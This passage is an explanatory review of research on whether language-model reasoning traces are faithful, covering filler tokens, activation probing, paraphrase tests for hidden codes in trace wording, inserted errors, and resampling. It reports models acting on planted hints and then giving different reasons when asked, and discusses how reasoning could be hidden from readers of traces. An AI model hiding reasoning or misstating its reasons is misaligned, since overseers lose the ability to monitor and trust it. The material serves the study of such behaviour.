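Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many newer models benefit from filler. The models had to answer 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, without a trace. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million tries. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 raised accuracy from 47% to 59%.

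These gains are small compared with those from a reasoning trace. Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the competition problems when it had 12,000 tokens for reasoning, so filler provided about an eighth of the improvement that reasoning did. Even with longer filler, counting to 3,000, it solved only 50%.

Greenblatt had told the model in the prompt that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". A commenter suggested that this wording alone might have improved the answers, so Greenblatt varied it.

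| Prompt | Accuracy of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| **No filler** | 45.2% |
| **Filler, described as extra space** | 51.1% |
| **Filler, no explanation** | 50.4% |
| **Filler, described as a distraction** | 51.1% |
| **Extra space promised, but no filler** | 45.8% |

The improvement came from the filler itself, and the description made almost no difference.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no detectable gain, which fits the null result from 2023. Some models gained more from repeated copies of the problem than from filler. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the arithmetic problems fell from 53% to 32% with filler but rose to 68% with ten copies of the problem. Repeating the problem also lets the model process the beginning again after seeing the end, so it doesn't isolate the effect of extra positions. Greenblatt warns that both problem sets involve a lot of arithmetic, and that filler may not help with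 other kinds of tasks.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models, including several released in 2026, on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. Each prompt included ten worked examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. These are the results for five of the 2026 models, with Opus 4.5 for comparison.

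| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| **GLM-5** | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| **Qwen3.5-397B** | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |

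The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic is probably too high. Baherwani and colleagues could not insert filler directly into the responses of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, and they warn that this may have affected which answers they could count. The test had 1,000 problems, but the error margins for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic are about what one would expect from 80 answers with filler and 410 without. If the missing answers were mostly to harder problems, the gain is inflated. The margins for multiplication are consistent with all 1,000 problems being counted, so the 7-point gain there is more reliable.

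Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. When Baherwani and colleagues used lists of animals or fruits as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy dropped from 91% to nearly zero because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote long outputs. A null or negative result with one type of filler is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use extra positions.

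A gain from filler does not prove hidden reasoning either. Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing on multiplication when the filler came before the question, which suggests that the model normally uses the filler positions to work on the question. But in one experiment with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from earlier text, and the gain remained even though the model could not have worked on the question at those positions. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

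### What the filler positions contain

To find out whether a model is working on the question, researchers have to look at its activations. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) did this with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

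For questions that required adding two facts, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the activations at each dot. The first fact tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

They then tested whether the answer depended on these activations. They used 500 pairs of questions like the Mozart one, each pair with the same number to add but different facts. While the model answered one question, they replaced its activations at the 100 dots with those from the other question. Among all possible next tokens, the other question's answer rose from about 96th most likely to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the activations at the dots affected the answer, even though the text showed only dots.

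This counts against treating an uninformative trace as evidence that the model did no intermediate work. It does not show that models do similar hidden work while writing ordinary traces, because the experimenters had suppressed ordinary reasoning. Filler can also help when the model writes it itself. Kimi K2.5, told not to reason in words, wrote its own filler as asked in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

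Filler is also useful in truncation experiments. If an experimenter deletes 300 tokens and accuracy falls by 10 points, replacing those tokens with 300 tokens of filler shows how much of the lost accuracy is recovered without their content.

### Paraphrasing a trace

A paraphrase tests whether the wording of a trace carries information that readers would miss. Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first few sentences of each trace without seeing the question. The original model then wrote the rest of the trace and answered. They did not paraphrase whole traces because the last sentences usually state the answer, which a paraphrase would repeat. Accuracy was close to that of the original traces on almost all tasks.

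The design has a gap because the original model wrote the remaining sentences in its own words and could have restored any information the paraphrase removed. The test also predates today's reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding correct answers. This training might lead a model to develop a private code. For example, it could record an intermediate result by using a numbered list instead of a bulleted one, then rely on that choice later.

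Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for codes of this kind in 2025. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved math problems correctly. Roger then fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases. If the wording had carried useful information, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two copies had almost the same accuracy on MATH, a standard set of math problems.

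Both did far better than copies trained to answer without a trace. Roger also trained a smaller base model to count to 3,000 before answering, and it too did poorly, so extra positions could not explain the benefit of the traces.

### How much wording did the paraphrases scramble?

Commenters doubted that the paraphrases differed enough from the original traces. If the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted list and every bulleted list into a paragraph, any information encoded in the choice between numbered and bulleted lists would survive in a new form, and the base model could learn to use it. Equal accuracy would then show only that the paraphrases had preserved this information.

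Roger agreed that this was a concern but thought it unlikely to matter much. The paraphraser had followed rules that standardised the style, so many of the original distinctions should have disappeared, and random sampling had varied the wording further. Roger guessed that the paraphrases had broken at least 20% of the link between wording and meaning. If the benefit of a code falls in proportion to how much of it is scrambled, then

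benefit of the code ≤ difference in accuracy ÷ share scrambled.

Roger's bound was about 7 percentage points, which implies a measured difference of about 1.4, since dividing by 20% multiplies the difference by five. Having a trace added more than 50 points, so even at this limit a code in the wording would have contributed fairly little. Roger said that a difference of 5 points in a future model would be a reason for serious concern, because the same calculation would allow for a code contributing up to 25 points.

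The bound depends on uncertain assumptions. The 20% figure was a judgement based on reading the paraphrases, and the benefit of a code need not fall in proportion to the amount removed. A model that recorded the same information in several ways could lose a fifth of the code and perform just as well. Roger, who called the argument a rough sketch, also pointed out that a small part of the visible reasoning might produce most of the 50-point gain.

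Another commenter asked whether the fine-tuning had been too short for the base model to learn a code. If so, neither copy would have learned one, and their scores would match even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied heavily on a code. Roger replied that the copy trained on the original traces would then have done much worse than the model that wrote them, but it had done only slightly worse. This is a better answer than the one about scrambling because it relies on a measured difference, which shows that the copy could do nearly as well as the original model whether or not it had learned a code.

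The experiment therefore counts against the idea that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematical ability depended heavily on a code in its phrasing. The traces could still carry information in the choice of steps, such as which example to try first, because a good paraphrase keeps those choices. The experiment is also weak evidence about models that have to keep their traces short, because Roger's traces had a generous length limit, and commenters pointed out that a tighter limit creates more pressure to pack information into the wording.

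### Paraphrasing while the model writes

A more direct test would replace each paragraph with a paraphrase as soon as the model finishes it, so that the model continues without access to its original wording. This would not require fine-tuning. If the model still reached the right answers, the original wording of those paragraphs could not have mattered much.

A fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret. The model would be continuing from text in a style it never uses, which could distract it even if its own wording had carried no code. Roger found this kind of effect in an exploratory trial, where asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 points. That drop is as large as the maximum benefit that Roger's bound allows for a code.

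A fair comparison would use blocks in both conditions and paraphrase them in only one. That would control for any drop in performance caused by the blocks, but not for the unfamiliar style. One proposal in the comments was to fine-tune the model on traces divided into blocks before running the test, so that at least the format would be familiar.

### Matching the amount of computation

Experiments that compare answers with and without a trace have a similar problem with their controls, because the text, the model's internal states and the amount of computation all change together. To separate them, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* proposes a design with six conditions:

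- a baseline
- a change to the content of the trace
- a trace of similar length without the relevant content
- a targeted change to the model's activations
- a sham change to the activations
- extra computation with no targeted change to either

If changing the content of the trace has an effect that the similar-length control lacks, the visible text matters. Comparing targeted with sham changes to the internal states similarly tests whether those states matter. If extra computation alone produces most of the gains, neither the text nor any particular internal state is needed to explain them. Filler can serve in this design as a trace with no relevant content.

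The paper compares methods that use similar amounts of computation. On GSM8K-Platinum, a set of school mathematics problems, methods that changed internal states beat the best alternative by 1.9 percentage points. On HotpotQA, where the model had to follow a written search plan, methods that changed the text won by 2.3 points. Using more computation, for instance on extra samples, won by 3.4 points on MATH, and there was no clear winner on a programming benchmark. The paper concludes that reasoning happens mainly in internal states by default, except when a task forces the model to use its written steps or rewards extensive search.

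These margins are small, and they depend on how the paper weights different kinds of computation, such as generating a token and changing an activation. Removing activations or corrupting the trace gives more direct evidence. On GSM8K-Platinum, removing a selected set of activations lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a sham removal did. Corrupting the trace while keeping those activations lowered accuracy by 4.9 points less than removing them while keeping the trace. On HotpotQA, corrupting the trace lowered accuracy by 1.9 points more than removing the activations.

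The paper treats the filler results of Pfau and colleagues as evidence that computation in general is important. Later work by Brauer and colleagues weakens that interpretation, because the extra positions held particular facts and replacing them changed the answers. In that case the benefit came from both computation and specific internal states, which a filler test cannot separate.

Internal states and text are also hard to separate, because a model can use its trace only by computing activations from it. Removing activations may therefore remove the model's ability to use the trace, so a large effect is compatible with the answer depending heavily on the text. To argue that the text was unimportant, an experimenter would have to change its content, keep its length the same, and find that the answers don't change.

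## Inserting errors and false steps

An experimenter can put an error into one step of a trace, which changes what the trace states but barely changes its length. Usually, the experimenter takes a trace that led to a known answer, replaces one step with a false version, deletes everything after it, and lets the model write the rest of the trace and a new answer. Unlike forced answering, this lets the model keep reasoning after the edit, so it has a chance to recover from the error.

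The model can continue from the false step in three ways. In error propagation, it builds on the false step and reaches a wrong answer. In self-correction, it points out the mistake and recovers. In a bypass, it continues as if the false step were not there and still reaches the original answer.

### Adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues ran this test alongside early answering. In one of their algebra questions, 30% of the fictional Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners own at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four, and the options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%.

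In its original trace, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. In the altered trace, the second sentence gave the share as 20% instead of 24%. Continuing from there, the model calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The error changed the answer even though the correct figure was still in the question.

Lanham and colleagues present this as a case of a model choosing the option closest to its result, but the result, 6%, is slightly closer to 7.2% than to 4.67%. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have recorded no change even though the error had carried through the whole calculation. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide the effect of an inserted error.

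As with truncation, they calculated an area that is roughly the share of answers that changed. It was 0.52 on AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA, 0.07 on ARC Easy and between 0.11 and 0.23 on the other five tasks. Every score was higher than in the truncation test, and the tasks came in almost the same order. Larger effects make sense, because a false step supplies a wrong value, while truncation leaves the model free to work out the right one. But the model also resampled the rest of each trace, so some answers would have changed without any error. Comparing against continuations from the unaltered sentence would show how many. The scores may also understate the effect of errors, because the model that wrote the mistakes produced a plausible one in at least 80% of cases, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have contained one.

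### What an unchanged answer can mean

If replacing a true step with a false one leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have detected the error and repaired it. A model that ignored the false step would probably have ignored the true one as well, whereas a model that repaired it was using the trace, and its answer may have depended on the true step.

A model could detect an error without writing anything about it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether a trace was correct. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the probe scored 0.95, or 0.79 from the first step alone. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. The models rated their confidence in wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5, only slightly below the 4.87 for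 correct ones.

The score at the first step suggests that the probe was partly detecting hard questions, since many of those traces may not have contained an error yet. Yuan and colleagues also tried four ways of using the signal to fix errors, including activation patching, and all of them failed. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for silent recovery more directly. It inserts arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and checks both the rest of the trace and the final answer against the correct solution.

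A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have detected the error but been unable to fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that four open-weight models solved fewer than 40% of cases even when the experimenter showed them where the error was.

### Error propagation on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu sorted continuations into all three categories. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult logic, language and arithmetic tasks). Of the 11,390 questions, they kept the 7,691 that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three steps.

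They used seven kinds of edit. On GSM8K they changed a number or swapped an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BBH they confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the correct answer, reversed a conclusion, added a misleading analogy, or contradicted a factual premise. They made each edit a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace, which gave 21,238 classified continuations.

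| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error propagation** | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| **Self-correction** | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| **Bypass** | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| **Accuracy before editing** | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

The split between bypass and self-correction depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that judged the continuations. Jia and Mu re-judged all 15,336 continuations in which the error did not propagate, using four different prompts, and the share classed as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In one disputed case, the altered step gave "not(True)" as true, and Gemma continued calculating with the correct value without comment. The judge counted this as an implicit correction under the original prompt, but two human annotators counted it as a bypass. The text does not show whether Gemma had detected the error.

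The propagation rate had to stay the same under all four prompts, because Jia and Mu define propagation by a wrong final answer and re-judged only the other continuations. The human check is more informative. On 500 continuations, the annotators always agreed with each other about whether an error had propagated, and they agreed with the published label in 96.2% of cases. They agreed with the full three-way published label in only 76.0% of cases.

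The annotators also found scoring errors in the BBH results. Of 35 continuations labelled as propagation, 14 had reached the right answer, but the scoring software had misread them, usually by picking up a stray letter "A". If that error rate held throughout BBH, propagation there would fall from 40.9% to about 25%, close to the rate on MMLU. A random sample of 25 BBH continuations showed a similar drop, from 44% to 24%.

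Variation within MMLU is better evidence that difficulty matters, because the annotators found no scoring errors among the MMLU continuations labelled as propagation. The propagation rate was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma answered 93% of questions correctly, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it answered 36% correctly. But guessing among four options would get 25% right, so many of the correct answers in college mathematics were probably lucky, and almost any disturbance could overturn a lucky answer. A harmless edit at the same point would show how much of the 52.2% is due to the error itself.

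### Does difficulty explain 98.8% of the effect?

Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations, including extra ones that applied text edits to GSM8K and numerical edits to harder tasks. They report that task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance, the type of edit for 0.8% and the interaction between them for 0.4%. Deviance measures how badly a model fits the data, and the explained deviance is the amount by which these three factors reduce it. The published propagation rates imply a total deviance of about 32,000, which the factors reduce by about 3,600. Difficulty therefore explains about 11% of the total deviance, and most of the variation between continuations has other causes.

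Edit type also has a large effect that the figure does not show. The propagation rates below are for the same two types of edit on GSM8K and BBH's multistep arithmetic task.

| | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| **Numerical edit** | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| **Text edit** | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Moving to the harder task raises propagation by 12 points with text edits and by 61 points with numerical edits, an interaction of 48.5 points (64.5 − 18.6 − 3.9 + 6.5). On multistep arithmetic, the type of edit makes a difference of 46 points, so it can't be a minor factor there.

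The statistical model gives this interaction so little weight because of how the data are arranged. The model has four levels of difficulty, and the hardest contains only numerical edits on multistep arithmetic. Jia and Mu also made 612 text edits on that task, but the hardest level excludes them, so much of the 46-point difference between edit types is counted as an effect of difficulty. The shares also depend on the number of continuations in each group, and only 939 of the 28,584 continuations followed numerical edits on multistep arithmetic. Difficulty's share stayed above 96% when Jia and Mu pooled all of BBH into one level and when they entered the factors in a different order, but neither change balances the data.

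The pattern differs on BBH's other two computational tasks, where text edits propagated more often than numerical edits (22.6% against 18.9% of cases on Boolean expressions, and 24.2% against 16.2% on object counting). Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number does harm only when the task is itself arithmetic. The size of the change made little difference on multistep arithmetic, where errors propagated in 68.1% of cases after adding one to a number and 64.5% after doubling it and adding three. A better summary is that errors propagate most when the task is hard for the model and the altered step supplies something the calculation needs.

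Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less accurate than Gemma and propagated errors more often, at rates of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had rates of only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to self-checking learned in training. However, they edited the numbered steps that this model writes after its trace, and left the trace intact. The model could have used the trace to recover, so the results do not show how it handles errors inside the trace.

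### Errors inside the traces of reasoning models

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did edit the traces themselves. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. At five points between 10% and 90% of the way through each trace, they made one of these changes and sampled eight continuations:

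- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters inserted into the current step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong reasoning step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic

A model counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered on nearly all the problems, whatever the change, and edits near the start lowered recovery rates the most. For changes made 30% of the way through, the recovery rate was 65% for the smallest model, 94% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 99% for QwQ-32B.

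They also let one model continue another's altered trace. QwQ-32B recovered from the smallest model's traces 97% of the time, while the smallest model recovered from QwQ's only 67% of the time. Recovery therefore depended mostly on which model continued the trace and hardly at all on which model had written it. A strong model may simply be able to rework the problem from the question. Because all nine models could already solve every problem, we can infer little from the high recovery rates about problems near the limit of a model's ability, where Jia and Mu found the most propagation.

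After noise or misleading text, the models wrote many more sentences expressing doubt, such as "Wait, that's not quite right". The share of these sentences returned to its normal level of about 15% within five sentences. von Recum and colleagues call doubt a central recovery mechanism, but their own test gave mixed results. On the logic problems, they added the word "Wait" after each change. This raised recovery by 20.5 percentage points when the change was an unrelated opening early in the trace, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step. Recovery from wrong steps was already high, which left little room for improvement, but the test provides no evidence that expressing doubt repairs a wrong step.

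Recovering also made the traces longer. These are the changes in length for three of the models, excluding the inserted text.

| Model | Correct step from another model | Wrong step | Wikipedia paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 0% | +9% | +124% | −60% |
| **QwQ-32B** | +8% | +16% | +167% | −44% |
| **Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus** | +404% | +390% | +625% | +331% |

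The first column is a control. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote traces about five times as long after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct one, so the error was not the cause. A wrong step lengthened the other eight models' traces by 9% to 32%. An irrelevant paragraph lengthened traces far more than an error did.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it kept the content. It also removed expressions of hedging and doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences. Seven models wrote shorter traces after a paraphrase, but Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote much longer ones, so shorter reasoning can't explain every loss. The comparison is also uneven, because a paraphrase rewrote the whole trace so far, while the other changes affected a single step. Still, the new wording may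 lower accuracy by changing how carefully the model continues, which would explain the losses without a hidden code.

Longer distractions are harder to recover from. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) interrupted a model's trace with the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question. They tested 15 open-weight models on questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts. Average recovery was 74.9% on mathematics and 59.1% on coding. Benchmark scores did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics score but recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

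Distractions at the beginning did the most harm. Models usually start by restating the question, and when Li and Goyal kept that first paragraph in place, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. The restatement only repeats what is already in the prompt, but it seems to keep the model on the right problem after a long passage about something else. A model that fails this test may have answered the wrong question rather than believed a false step.

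### Planting a decision and asking about it

An inserted sentence can also state a decision. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, there was one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then started the trace with a hint to leave that item out. The "plausible" hint gave a mild reason, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, and the "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason.

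They sampled 100 answers per request from three models under three conditions, 45,000 in total. After each hinted answer, they asked the model why the item was missing. They counted an acknowledgement only if the model both restated the planted reason and presented it as its own.

| Model | Item included: no hint | Item included: plausible hint | Item included: extreme hint | Acknowledged: plausible hint | Acknowledged: extreme hint |
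|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The hints changed the answers. When asked about the omission, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The main exception was Qwen3-235B, which acknowledged most of the plausible hints.

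DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 hinted answers. R1 kept the item in 43.6% of answers with a plausible hint, so asking why it was missing would make no sense in those cases. If they are in the total and none counted as an acknowledgement, R1's rate among the answers that did change would be about 63%, not 35%. The rate for extreme hints would rise only to about 7%, so the finding that models rarely admit to them holds either way.

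The experiment shows that a model can act on text in its trace and then omit that text when it explains itself. Anyone who read the trace would have seen the planted reason, so the omission is only in the explanation. The result does not show how much the original lists depended on the original traces, because the hint is close to an instruction, and a model that follows an instruction in its trace may still make little use of its ordinary reasoning.

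### Editing steps that should determine the answer

In ordinary traces, it is often unclear what the answer should be after an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false, and the weights of the true items add up to a grade, so changing one mark determines the new grade. In the other tasks, the intermediate structures are answers to fact-checking questions, a query about a table, and a record of a program's variables as it runs.

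They tested 12 models, with the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode switched off. They measured how often a model's answer matches the one implied by its own structure, and how often it matches both before and after that structure is edited. If a model's grades follow from its own rubrics 80% of the time, and from both the original and edited rubrics 60% of the time, the gap is 20 points. The average gap was 18 to 24 points on three tasks and 7 points on the table task.

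The gap was largest in the largest model, Qwen3-235B. Its predictions of what a program would output matched its own record of the variables 74% of the time, but they matched both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so a capable model could work out the true output directly. Jia and Mu count this behaviour as successful recovery, as do von Recum and colleagues. Somov and colleagues count it as a failure, because someone who corrects a rubric expects the grade to change. Whether a model should resist an edit therefore depends on whether the edit or the prompt is right.

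Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one. Spoiling an answer may be easier than repairing it, but the two kinds of edit were also tested on different questions. Somov and colleagues could correct a structure only where the model had got it wrong, and those questions were probably harder. Li and Goyal found something similar when they gave models the beginning of a stronger model's correct reasoning. They used mathematics problems that a model could solve in at most one of eight attempts. Even with this help, no model solved more than 9.2% of the questions common to all the models tested.

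The gap mostly disappeared when the model passed the structure to a software tool that applied the rule, falling below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the gap arose because models had difficulty applying the rule. But the tool also makes it harder to answer from the prompt alone, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the model had failed to apply the rule or had ignored the structure. For the program task, Somov and colleagues favour the second explanation. Telling models that someone might have edited the structure, and that it should take priority, gave small and inconsistent gains.

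### Early and late errors

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect of an error depends on its position in the trace. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logical deduction and GSM8K, using 100 samples per task. After corrupting a step they deleted the rest of the trace, as in other studies, but they did not let the model continue. They looked instead at the margin m between the score of the correct next token and that of its strongest competitor:

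effect = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If it falls to −2, so that a wrong token is now ahead, the effect is 150. A negative effect means that the model became more confident in the correct answer. (Ye and colleagues first divide each margin by a constant for the model, but the constant cancels out.)

They report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, where the effect peaks and after which further steps contribute little or even do harm. Their detailed results don't support a consistent horizon. The peak falls within that range in only three of the nine combinations of model and task. In two of the logical deduction cases it is at the last step, so there are no later steps where the effect could decline.

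The design also mixes the effect of the error with the effect of cutting the trace short. A trace with an error at step 6 of 8 also loses steps 7 and 8, while the clean trace used for comparison is complete. A weak effect could mean that the model did not rely on the corrupted step, or that the earlier steps were already enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

Gemma-2-9B's results on GSM8K show why it matters whether the model can continue after a corrupted step. When Ye and colleagues gave it no chance to continue, it lost an average of 61% of its margin. When Jia and Mu let it continue after numerical edits, only 3.9% of its answers became wrong. The measures differ, and Ye and colleagues also removed the later steps, but the contrast suggests that a corrupted step can strongly affect the next token without much changing the model's final answer.

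Studies that let the model continue after an inserted error find that early errors do more damage. In Jia and Mu's experiment, propagation fell from 33.5% for edits a quarter of the way through to 22.5% for edits three quarters through. Li and Goyal also found the worst results for errors near the start, as did von Recum and colleagues. A late error comes after more correct working, which the model can still use.

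### Planted errors and the model's own errors

For a model that takes in text from tools or other agents, the propagation rate estimates how often an error in that text would reach the answer. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors match the real ones. In Gemma's results on multistep arithmetic, for example, one kind of edit propagated more than three times as often as the other.

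Recovery rates for planted errors may also overstate how well a model recovers from its own. A model that would never have misread 24% as 20% will probably read the question correctly if it looks again. But when a model makes its own mistake, whatever caused it is likely still there when the model checks. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to correct planted errors transferred the skill poorly to their own errors, even when the planted errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

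A model may also treat inserted text as not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and Mahajan (2026) inserted statements contradicting models' usual preferences into the models' earlier responses. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions and never flagged a genuine response. Models often returned to their usual answer without saying that anything was wrong. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether they flagged the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

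These questions were about preferences, not steps in a calculation. But if a model did the same thing in a reasoning trace, it would look like a bypass, and the experimenter would conclude that the model ignores its trace when it had only rejected a sentence it would not have written. Avoiding this mistake requires on-policy edits. Macar and colleagues have measured how much the effects of on-policy and off-policy edits differ.

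## Resampling the rest of the trace from a chosen sentence

Resampling produces on-policy edits because the model writes the replacement text. It also lets the model finish its reasoning before it answers. The rollouts from one point in the trace give a distribution of answers, such as 70% A and 30% B. Resampling from one sentence later gives a second distribution. The difference between the two is the effect of that sentence.

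### Resampling at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token to look for forking tokens, which are single tokens whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models, and had it answer each question once, always choosing the most probable token. At each position in that response, they listed the tokens the model had given at least 5% probability and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the answers by the tokens' probabilities to get the distribution of answers at that position.

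One question required the model to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations sampled from any of the first 33 tokens most often ended with Robin Tunney, the correct answer. Then the model wrote "Mia" where it could have written "Robin", and nearly all continuations from there ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. In a physics question, the deciding token was a digit, and the model gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%. Other deciding tokens had no obvious meaning. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

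A statistical test found at least one sudden shift in 63% of responses on a letter-joining task, 27% to 43% on the mathematics and question-answering tasks, 7% on story writing, and 0% on a coin-flipping task. Each percentage is based on about 30 questions.

With only 30 continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the curve will jump around even where the true probability hasn't changed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined this noise in two 8-billion-parameter models, taking 200 samples for each option on 100 questions and 1,000 on two of those questions. Most of the small jumps disappeared, leaving long stretches where the distribution was flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp changes. Repeated estimates at the same position differed by about as much as would be expected from random sampling.

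*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar search, which Microsoft used to produce training data. It uses binary search to find tokens where the probability of a correct answer changes sharply. This avoids resampling at every position but can miss some of those tokens.

### Comparing answers with and without a sentence

For the long traces of reasoning models, Bogdan and colleagues resampled at sentences instead of tokens. For each sentence S, they compared 100 rollouts that start just after S with 100 that start just before it. In the second set, the model writes a new sentence T where S was and continues from there. If A is the answer in the first set and A′ the answer in the second, the simplest measure of the effect of S is

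resampling importance = D( p(A′) ‖ p(A) ),

where D is the KL divergence. Their main measure, counterfactual importance, uses only the rollouts in which T differs in meaning from S:

counterfactual importance = D( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ).

The filter is needed because a model that resumes just before S often writes S again in slightly different words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of rollouts are correct with S in place and 30% are correct when the model writes something different. Counting answers only as right or wrong, the counterfactual importance is

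0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58 nats,

where a nat is the unit of the KL divergence when it uses natural logarithms. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 new sentences merely restate S, and that those rollouts are also correct 80% of the time. Without the filter, the second set would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60% correct, and the importance would come out at only 0.10. The sentence would appear less than a fifth as important because the model was likely to write it anyway.

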